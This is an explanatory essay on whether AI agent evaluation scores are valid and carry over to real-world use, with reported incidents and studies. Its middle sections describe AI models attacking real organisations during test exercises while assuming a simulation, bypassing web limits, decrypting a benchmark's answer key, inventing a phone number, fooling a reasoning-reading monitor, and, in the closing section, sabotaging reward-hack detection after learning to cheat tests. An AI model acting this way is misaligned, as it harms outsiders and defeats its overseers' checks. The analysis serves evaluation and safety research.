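For tasks on websites, UIUC Kang Lab recommends frozen copies where possible. These keep the test the same for every agent, but they may lack the pop-ups and CAPTCHAs that Kirgis and colleagues list among the obstacles for web agents. A score on frozen pages can therefore support a claim about finding information on a website, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent copes with the live web. To test that, an evaluator could add a smaller set of live tasks and run the reference solver on the same day to check that the sites still work the way the grader requires.

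Some work, such as scientific research, depends on searching the open web. An evaluator can allow web access if the tasks are new and nobody has published the answers. These tasks are expensive to write, and the evaluator has to keep replacing them because agents can look up solutions once they appear online.

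## Do results from a test environment carry over to the real world?

An agent can pass a test without cheating, under a grader that makes no mistakes, and still do worse at real work than its score suggests. The error then comes from extrapolating from the test to the job. For example, Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR (2026) found that maintainers of software projects would decline to merge about half of the patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

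### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

The researchers recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted the patch or requested changes, much as they would with a real contribution, but ignored missing tests because the agents had not been instructed to write any.

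Maintainers review inconsistently, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, compared with 35 points before it.

The adjustment is right if reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Suppose they also accept 10% of bad patches. If q is the share of good patches, an acceptance rate of 34% means that

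0.34 = 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q)

which gives q = 41%, not 50%. An error in the other direction is possible too. Reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse than they are.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with this problem could be almost one in five. OpenAI's audit of hard tasks found overly strict tests far more often. If such tests are common, the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

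Part of the gap comes from scoring. The grader wrongly accepted some patches that did not fix the reported bug or that broke other code. Other accepted patches fixed the bug but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. For the calendar job, an agent might move the event to the right day by duplicating a date routine that the program already has. The bug is gone, so the grader correctly passes the patch, and the score is misleading only if read as the share of bugs the agent can close without help.

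The mixture of problems differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in that area. Two agents with the same test score can therefore leave a maintainer with different amounts of work.

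METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models. There is also no good evidence that the gap is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but among models that led the field when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

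The gap may help explain why METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, even though leading models could then complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

### Do benchmarks for the same ability agree?

Asking maintainers is expensive, and for many abilities there is no equivalent group to ask. Evaluators can instead compare a benchmark with other benchmarks. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less strongly with measures of different constructs. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test of anxiety had evidence of both, because it agreed with an established anxiety scale and hardly correlated with social class.

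*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published in September 2026, adapts these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Few benchmarks have been through enough validation to serve as a standard for the others, so the researchers compared whole groups. They sorted 17 capability benchmarks into four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks into seven, such as bias and refusal. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated Spearman's correlation for every pair of rankings. Without ties, this is

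ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. Some may be poor measures, or their builders may have defined concepts such as bias in different but defensible ways. In contrast, model rankings on capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly between different concepts as within the same one, so a buyer who knows a model's "knowledge" score may learn little more from its "reasoning" score.

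This lack of discrimination may not reflect a flaw in the benchmarks. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones may be better at everything. But that does not explain the results for every benchmark. The accuracy score on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, is supposed to measure bias, yet it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

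Strong correlations can also come from the way benchmarks are built. In some cases, benchmarks with the same scoring format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Shared flaws could also produce strong correlations between agent benchmarks. Suppose four agents can repair 50, 45, 40 and 35 of 100 bugs on their own, but the weaker ones copy more official fixes from the exposed version history, which adds 0, 10, 20 and 30 passes. They score 50, 55, 60 and 65, the reverse of their true order. A second benchmark that exposes its version history in the same way produces the same ranking, so the two rankings correlate perfectly even though both are wrong.

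The researchers drew on a design by Campbell and Fiske (1959) that addresses this problem by measuring several attributes, each with several methods. An evaluator could measure code repair with hidden tests and maintainers' reviews, and data analysis with hidden tests and expert reviews. If the two measures of code repair agree with each other more than the hidden-test scores for repair and analysis do, the scores probably depend more on the ability than on the method. The September study is not enough to assume this about agents' scores, because it excluded every benchmark with more than one turn in order to save computing power.

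### Was the model mistaken or reckless?

Extrapolation also assumes that an action means the same thing in the test as outside it. Publishing a malicious software package may be a clever solution on a sealed practice network, but on the real internet it is an attack on whoever installs the package. In one of the supposedly offline hacking exercises of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published such a package, and 15 outside machines ran it.

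Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs when it disclosed this incident and two others in July. It judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in logs that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million logs and found no others as serious.

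In September, Anthropic tested that judgement by cutting each saved log at a chosen point, editing what the model had just seen, and having the model continue from there many times. If a model attacked real systems because it was mistaken about them, better evidence that they were real should stop it, whereas such evidence should make little difference if the model was reckless.

| Model | Edit to the log | What the model then did |
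|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the internet is real | Wrote that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but acted against it about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host is live on the public internet | Never attacked by the original route, though it looked for a simulated one in 22% of continuations |
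| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target is a long-established business | Engaged the target in 67% of continuations, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Engaged the target in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of a real company's | Never backed off, compared with 5.5% without the edit |
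| Internal research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Always gave up soon after its intended target went offline |

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 was reckless and also reasoned with a bias, reading unclear evidence in whatever way let it continue. If it had only been mistaken, it should have attacked less often once it wrote that the target might be real, and if it had not cared at all, it should have ignored the plain statement too. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the log on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1%.

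The order of events also mattered. A reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it was the last thing in the log, but in only 40% when three more of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects that a model carries on mainly because it has already started. That tendency would also limit the experiments, because they replay logs in which the model was already moving toward an attack and don't measure how often it would start one.

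Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which evidence that the company was real could not correct. It had already identified the company as real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise, partly because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. It rarely checked this assumption. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

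The internal research model had looked like the most reassuring of the three. It recognised a real company during its run and stopped, and in July Anthropic cautiously cited this as a sign that newer models respond better. But when the log was replayed from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the single run had given too favourable an impression.

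The environment also caused some of the persistence. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run. To test whether a model gives up on an impossible task, an evaluator has to provide a working way to end it.

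Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their written reasoning alone. Automated judges can also rely too heavily on that reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Evaluators who use a model to read logs could have it judge each run with and without the reasoning, then look closely at the runs where the results differ.

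### Replications and later incidents

To measure how common this behaviour is, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

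The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up. The replications also cannot separate the two explanations, because whenever Mythos 5 did serious harm, it had already written, this time correctly, that the whole environment or the people in it were fake. The newer models likewise acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was a simulation. The 33% rate therefore describes what Mythos 5.1 does in a simulation it recognises as one, and using it to predict behaviour on the real internet requires the same uncertain extrapolation as before.

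Training may make models more likely to mistake a real environment for a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one during training is usually correct. Anthropic suggests that models may have learned to favour this conclusion whenever they are unsure.

Such behaviour can also occur without a false statement about internet access. In the exercise AISI reported in August, it had deliberately given agents internet access. In ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The faulty prompt in some runs does not fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred when the agent had the instructions it needed.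 AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The nine runs are not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

Those were still hacking exercises, in which the task is to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes milder behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide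 that included the words "I may have information regarding this case."

A grader could reasonably count that form as a completed task on a mock website, but on a real one it wastes detectives' time. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a less drastic measure, a classifier that monitors runs as they happen. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

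### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is in a test. A model may act differently when it doesn't suspect a test, so its test results may not carry over to the real world. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

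A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its capability scores. Anthropic investigated runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes guessed that its question came from a test, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. This strategy would not work on real users' questions, which have no answer key.

It is hard to predict which way a model's awareness of being tested will distort the results. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and so look safer than it is. The hacking incidents suggest the opposite can also happen, since a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would refuse to do to real people. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse than the test result.

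High test awareness also leaves little evidence about how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If a model voices suspicion in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 runs are left without it. Even if the model misbehaves in none of those 20, its true rate of misbehavior in such runs could be as high as 14%. The 20 runs may not be typical, because something about them made the model less suspicious. The model may also have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

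In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked like a test. According to a passage of its system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in the real situations.

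Evaluators can partly address this by editing logs to add signs of a test to some runs and remove them from others, then comparing what the model does. If its behaviour hardly changes, its suspicion that it is being tested probably matters less to the result. The comparison depends on the quality of the edits, though, and Mythos 5 showed that a cue can change what a model writes about its situation without changing what it does.

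### Testing agents in the real world

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent real work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) recommends using a few long, messy tasks, usually on live services, and having people assess the agent's work mainly by reading the logs. People may also step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluations can have these features to different degrees. The paper counts an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler as an open-world evaluation, even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was a single long task that people examined closely.

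In their own trial, the researchers told an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Existing benchmarks test whether an agent can write such an app. This agent also had to sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded with one manual intervention, which the researchers consider avoidable, after it lost the location of some stored credentials. The run cost about $1,000. Development accounted for only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

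Using Apple's actual review process makes the test considerably more realistic, because nobody has to guess whether a simulation resembles it. A person can also clear a CAPTCHA that would have made the agent fail a benchmark task. The logs recorded behaviour that a pass-or-fail score would hide, such as the agent giving Apple a made-up phone number. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple their results four weeks before publishing, and warn that app stores should prepare for agents that submit spam in large numbers.

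A single success is weak evidence of how often an agent will succeed, since even an agent with a 5% success rate will sometimes pass on its first attempt. Single attempts are even weaker evidence for comparing agents. If two agents each succeed half the time and each gets one attempt, their results will differ in half of all such trials, even though neither agent is better. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models.

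Repeating the trial later does not fully solve this, because Apple may have changed its rules and the agent may find a description of the earlier attempt online. A human evaluator who fixes too many obstacles may end up doing part of the agent's work. An evaluation on a live service can also harm outsiders, as the police tip and the break-in at Hugging Face did by accident, so live evaluations suit app development much better than hacking.

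Open-world evaluation therefore works better as a check on a benchmark than as a replacement for one. A company that wants an agent to repair its software could use a benchmark to choose between candidates, then give the best one ten new bugs from its own records and have its maintainers review the patches. If they merge four, the agent's true merge rate could be from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide a range to rank agents. But the maintainers' reasons for rejecting the other six would show whether the agent fails to fix the bugs or writes working code that nobody wants to maintain.

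## What happens when flawed scores are used to decide about dangerous capabilities?

A company that chooses the wrong repair agent can replace it, but a developer that wrongly concludes its model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks may release it without the safeguards it needs. The developer may learn of the mistake only after someone has used the model to do harm.

Developers use capability thresholds to make these decisions. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI says a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown weaknesses in many hardened (strongly protected) real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, of every severity, without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

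Neither condition includes a test score, so evaluators have to choose the tests, decide which results would show that a model meets a condition, and argue from those results to a rating, which is the decision step in Kane's chain of inferences. Their conclusion affects how strictly the developer restricts the model. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for Astra, which refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

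The effect of a flawed score also depends on where the burden of proof lies. Shah and colleagues describe evaluators who typically use low scores to argue that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI instead put the burden on showing that the capability was absent when it announced, before it had finished testing Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical level. If a broken tool leaves evaluators unsure, a developer that follows OpenAI's policy may add unnecessary safeguards, while one that accepts a low score as sufficient evidence may leave out safeguards it needs.

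### Why ruling a capability out takes more evidence

One clean success may be enough to show that a model has a capability. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The seven failures are relevant to how reliable the model is, but they do not cast doubt on whether it can complete the attack. If AISI had made only three attempts, a model with the same 30% success rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of failing all of them (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

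To rule a capability out, evaluators need evidence that a capable agent would have succeeded in the same environment. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model is over a threshold. Their test has 90% *sensitivity*, so it gives a positive result for 90% of models over the threshold, and 90% *specificity*, so it gives a negative result for 90% of models under it. The chance that a model with a negative result is still over the threshold is

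P(over | negative) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

where p is the initial probability, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. With these numbers, it is 0.03/0.66, or 4.5%.

If faults in the environment make half of the otherwise successful runs fail, sensitivity falls to 45%, and the chance that a model with a negative result is over the threshold rises to 21%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such models.

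| | Sound environment | Faulty environment |
|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold, positive result | 270 | 135 |
| Over the threshold, negative result | 30 | 165 |
| Under the threshold, positive result | 70 | 70 |
| Under the threshold, negative result | 630 | 630 |
| Share of negatives that are over the threshold | 4.5% | 21% |
| Share of positives that are over the threshold | 79% | 66% |

The table assumes that the faults do not change the number of false positives. If they halved that number too, a negative result would leave a 20% chance instead of 21%.

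This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose adding safeguards causes a developer a loss of one unit, and releasing an over-threshold model without them causes society a loss of ten. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being over the threshold. The developer can reasonably leave them out after a negative result from the sound environment, but should add them after the same result from the faulty one. If nobody has noticed the faults, the developer will believe the chance is 4.5% and wrongly leave the safeguards out.

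A test can lose half of its successful runs without any single large fault. *Measurement Without Validity* gives the example of an evaluation that loses 30% of its valid signal in task generation, 20% in user simulation and 25% in grading. If the losses are independent, only 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The paper presents this as a rough model, since real faults may overlap. The arithmetic is exact if each fault independently turns its share of passes into failures.

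Repeating the test helps only if the faults vary from run to run. Suppose there is a 30% chance before testing that a model is over the capability threshold, and a separate 50% chance that some fault blocks every run. Suppose also that, in a working environment, models over the threshold always succeed and others never do. Even after a thousand failures, there would still be an 18% chance that the model is over the threshold (0.15/0.85). Running a reference solver would reduce this uncertainty and take much less work than another thousand runs.

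Faults that hide capability do less damage to a positive result. In the table, they lower the reliability of a positive from 79% to 66%, but only because some positives are false. If the evaluators could remove all 70 false positives by reading the logs, every remaining positive would be correct in either environment. Someone checking a claim that a capability is present should therefore look first for shortcuts, while someone checking a claim that it is absent should look first for obstacles, such as broken tools, small budgets and refusals. Checking in only one direction would bias a benchmark score, but it is a sensible way to look for the error that would overturn a particular decision.

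### Zero Energy

In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the error probably made the task easier. AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, its simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra took it over in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*).

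Nobody had planted a route into the network, so AISI had no built-in solution to prove that the range was solvable. If it had tested only the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, it could not have known whether the model was too weak or the task was impossible. Because the Astra models succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are better evidence that it lacks the capability, at least with the scaffold and budget AISI gave it.

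The setup error in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to infer from the scores.

| Inference from the result | Effect of the setup error |
|---|---|
| The Astra models could take over the network as it actually stood | None |
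| They are better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol | None, if all three models had the same starting access |
| They can find a way in that nobody planted | Small, because the error was an accident too, but it left the network weaker than its designers intended |
| They could take over the network with the router set up correctly | Large, because nobody saw whether they could get past the outer machines |
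| A takeover takes GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and costs $168 | Large, because these figures may leave out a whole stage of the attack |

The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over the intended network is wrong only if the router error hid a first stage that is nearly impossible for the model. Suppose the model could get past the outer machines in only a quarter of its attempts, and then always finished the job. In 12 independent runs, it would still have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI could find out how hard the first stage is by correcting the router and running the test again.

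Even without the error, other features of the test would limit what it shows about real companies. Zorz lists AISI's caveats. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems watched for attacks or responded to them. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Not all of these differences favour the attacker, since a real network may contain forgotten old systems that are easier to break into. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

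AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. That seems justified for the second of OpenAI's two conditions, which concerns new attack strategies. The agents received only an objective, and AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. But it is doubtful whether Zero Energy counts as a "hardened target", because nobody was defending it and the router was misconfigured.

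The range gives less support for the first condition, which concerns many real critical systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the Elite challenges, the most difficult group. These results do not conflict with AISI's conclusion, because a model needs to meet only one of the conditions to count as Critical, and concluding from the Elite failures that the model lacks the capability would require separate evidence.

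OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model, about two weeks before AISI published. The setup error did not cause that rating, although it weakens one piece of evidence for it. The error also pushed the result towards caution, so if the rating turned out to be wrong, OpenAI would have restricted the model more than necessary. An error that made the Astra models fail could have done far more harm.

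The NCSC used the same result for another purpose, telling organisations to reassess their resilience. A test with safeguards off suits that purpose, but the 12 successes do not show the risk from the public version.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range to remain unsolved for much longer. In April, AISI had reported the first complete solution of another range, The Last Ones, which had a small and weakly defended network. A model now solves Zero Energy on every run, so the range can no longer show whether that model's successor is more capable, and developers have one fewer hard test that their models might fail.

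### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

Anthropic has a similar problem with tests of whether its models could automate AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that the best task-based tests had saturated: models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. When tests can no longer produce a reassuring score, a developer has to rely more on argument. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

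Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this kind about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are that severe, unknown misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists limitations, including that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Setting out claims and limitations in this way is close to what Kane asks for, because readers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

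METR reviewed the argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

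A reviewer can agree with a conclusion while rejecting the evidence for it. Suppose a reviewer has independent reasons to put the chance of a serious problem at 2%. A negative result from the faulty test in the earlier example lowers this to about 1.2%. The reviewer then agrees that the risk is low, but almost entirely for the independent reasons. If a more capable model raised the initial chance to 30%, the same negative result would lower it only to 21%. METR's agreement is therefore a poor reason to trust Anthropic's methods on the next model.

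The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says that it did not change any conclusions in response to the company's comments. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that one safeguard, the company's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

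METR has judged Anthropic's case on automated research in much the same way. In the original version of its review of the February report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much greater access to non-public data for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. A developer that treats low risk as proof that a model is below the threshold would therefore miss the warning.

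A rating can also depend on safeguards that nobody has checked recently. The same blogger reports that Anthropic raised an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Better capability tests would not have revealed this gap.

### Are the consequences part of validity?

Suppose a broken tool lowers a model's hacking score, the developer leaves out a safeguard, and a criminal uses the model in an attack. Validity theorists disagree about whether the attack should count in judging the test's validity. Messick thinks it should, because his concept of validity includes the actions people base on scores. But he treats harm as a measurement problem, which evaluators should investigate as part of validation, only if it stems from a flaw in the test, such as construct-irrelevant difficulty. He considers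 harm that follows from an accurate score a problem of social policy.

The attack in this example belongs to the first kind. In an example of the second, an accurate high score leads a developer to withhold a model, so hospitals cannot use it to find weaknesses in their own networks. A better test would not help the hospitals. Someone has to weigh their loss against the danger of releasing the model.

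Cizek argues that evaluators should ask what scores mean separately from whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Evidence on one question cannot make up for missing evidence on the other. A biology exam may measure knowledge of biology well, but that does not settle whether schools should require it for a diploma. If the requirement kept more students in school, that would not show that the exam measures biology. Cizek also objects that nobody has produced the integrated judgement of meaning and use that Messick's definition calls for.

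Borsboom and Mellenbergh take a similar position, and Cizek quotes their remark that validity "cannot by itself justify" uses such as selection. That remark fits the causal account of validity they proposed with van Heerden, because whether differences in hacking ability cause differences in scores does not depend on what a developer or government later does with those scores.

Cizek accepts that consequences can sometimes reveal a fault in the measurement. In an experiment described by the psychologist Robert Guion, people packed golf balls from an assembly line, and men did worse because the line was too close for their longer arms. Their higher failure rate showed that arm length was affecting a score meant to measure packing speed. Similarly, a real attack with a low-scoring model could give evaluators a reason to check the test for a broken tool, though they might instead find that the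 attacker had a better scaffold or a larger budget.

The two sides agree about the broken tool. Messick would call it a measurement problem, and Cizek would call it a failure to establish what the score means. They differ on when an evaluator's work is finished. In Cizek's framework, AISI can establish what 12 successes on Zero Energy mean and treat what OpenAI should do about them as a separate question with its own evidence. He suggests that people who defend a use of a score borrow from programme evaluation, which studies costs, benefits and everyone affected. Messick considers validation incomplete until someone has also examined the likely effects of using the result.

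For dangerous-capability tests, it seems best to report the two conclusions separately but plan the test with its intended use in mind. The earlier 21% is a conclusion about the model, and evaluators can improve it by repairing the environment. The 10% cut-off depends on how bad a wrong decision would be, so log analysis can't determine it. If evaluators reported only "safeguards unnecessary", a reader who judged the consequences of error differently could not reach a different decision from the same evidence. But evaluators need to know the intended use to decide whether to focus on finding shortcuts or obstacles, and how small the remaining uncertainty has to be.

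*Measurement Without Validity* recommends stricter standards for graders when the stakes are higher. It calls for chance-corrected agreement between raters of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 when a score determines deployment or legal compliance. The two higher thresholds are the paper's own proposals. All three concern only consistency, so a grader that reliably makes the same mistake could meet them.

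Running a test can cause harm regardless of how anyone uses the score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four cases in which misconfigured exercises let Claude models into real organisations' systems. Those organisations would have suffered the same intrusions even if Anthropic had discarded the scores. Messick's distinction between harm from valid and invalid scores does not fit these cases well, because the same misconfiguration could harm outsiders whether or not it changed a score. Evaluators therefore have to check both that a test is safe to run and that its results mean what they should.

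### Risks that public benchmarks leave out

Scores can also mislead decision-makers about a whole category of risk if the available benchmarks hardly test it. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the taxonomy of model capabilities in the EU AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the taxonomy, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, 31.2% concerned how reliably it performs, and 7.2% concerned everything else. None of the questions covered capabilities central to a loss of human control over AI, including evading oversight, self-replication and developing AI autonomously.

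A test with no tasks for a capability is the most extreme case of construct underrepresentation. It can never give a positive result for that capability, so its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%. If a regulator estimates a 30% chance that a model has the capability before the test, a negative result gives no reason to change that estimate. A developer could report excellent results on thousands of questions without providing any evidence on whether its model can evade oversight.

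However, counting questions is a crude way to measure coverage. One long task in which an agent tries to copy itself to another machine could reveal more about self-replication than thousands of multiple-choice questions, but it would barely change a count of 194,955. The finding also concerns public benchmarks, and evaluators test for some of these behaviours in other ways. For example, AISI has examined how readily models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company.

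The gap matters most when people use benchmarks because they are available. Hallucination is relatively easy to test with fixed questions and an answer key. Testing whether a model evades oversight requires a simulated environment that includes oversight, which is expensive to build and can fail in all the ways agentic tests do. If regulators accept whatever public scores exist, developers have little reason to pay for the more difficult tests. Relying on private tests instead may leave outsiders unable to check the environment for faults, and a few evaluators' mistakes could affect every decision.

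### When models train in exploitable environments

Developers can also use test environments for training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a grader rewards it, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In a benchmark, an exposed fix only inflates the score, but in training it also teaches the agent to look for fixes to copy.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else such training can teach. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were exploitable. One trick was to make the test program stop early and report success, which earned the model its reward without solving the task.

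At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts. The faulty grader therefore affected behaviour far outside programming tests.

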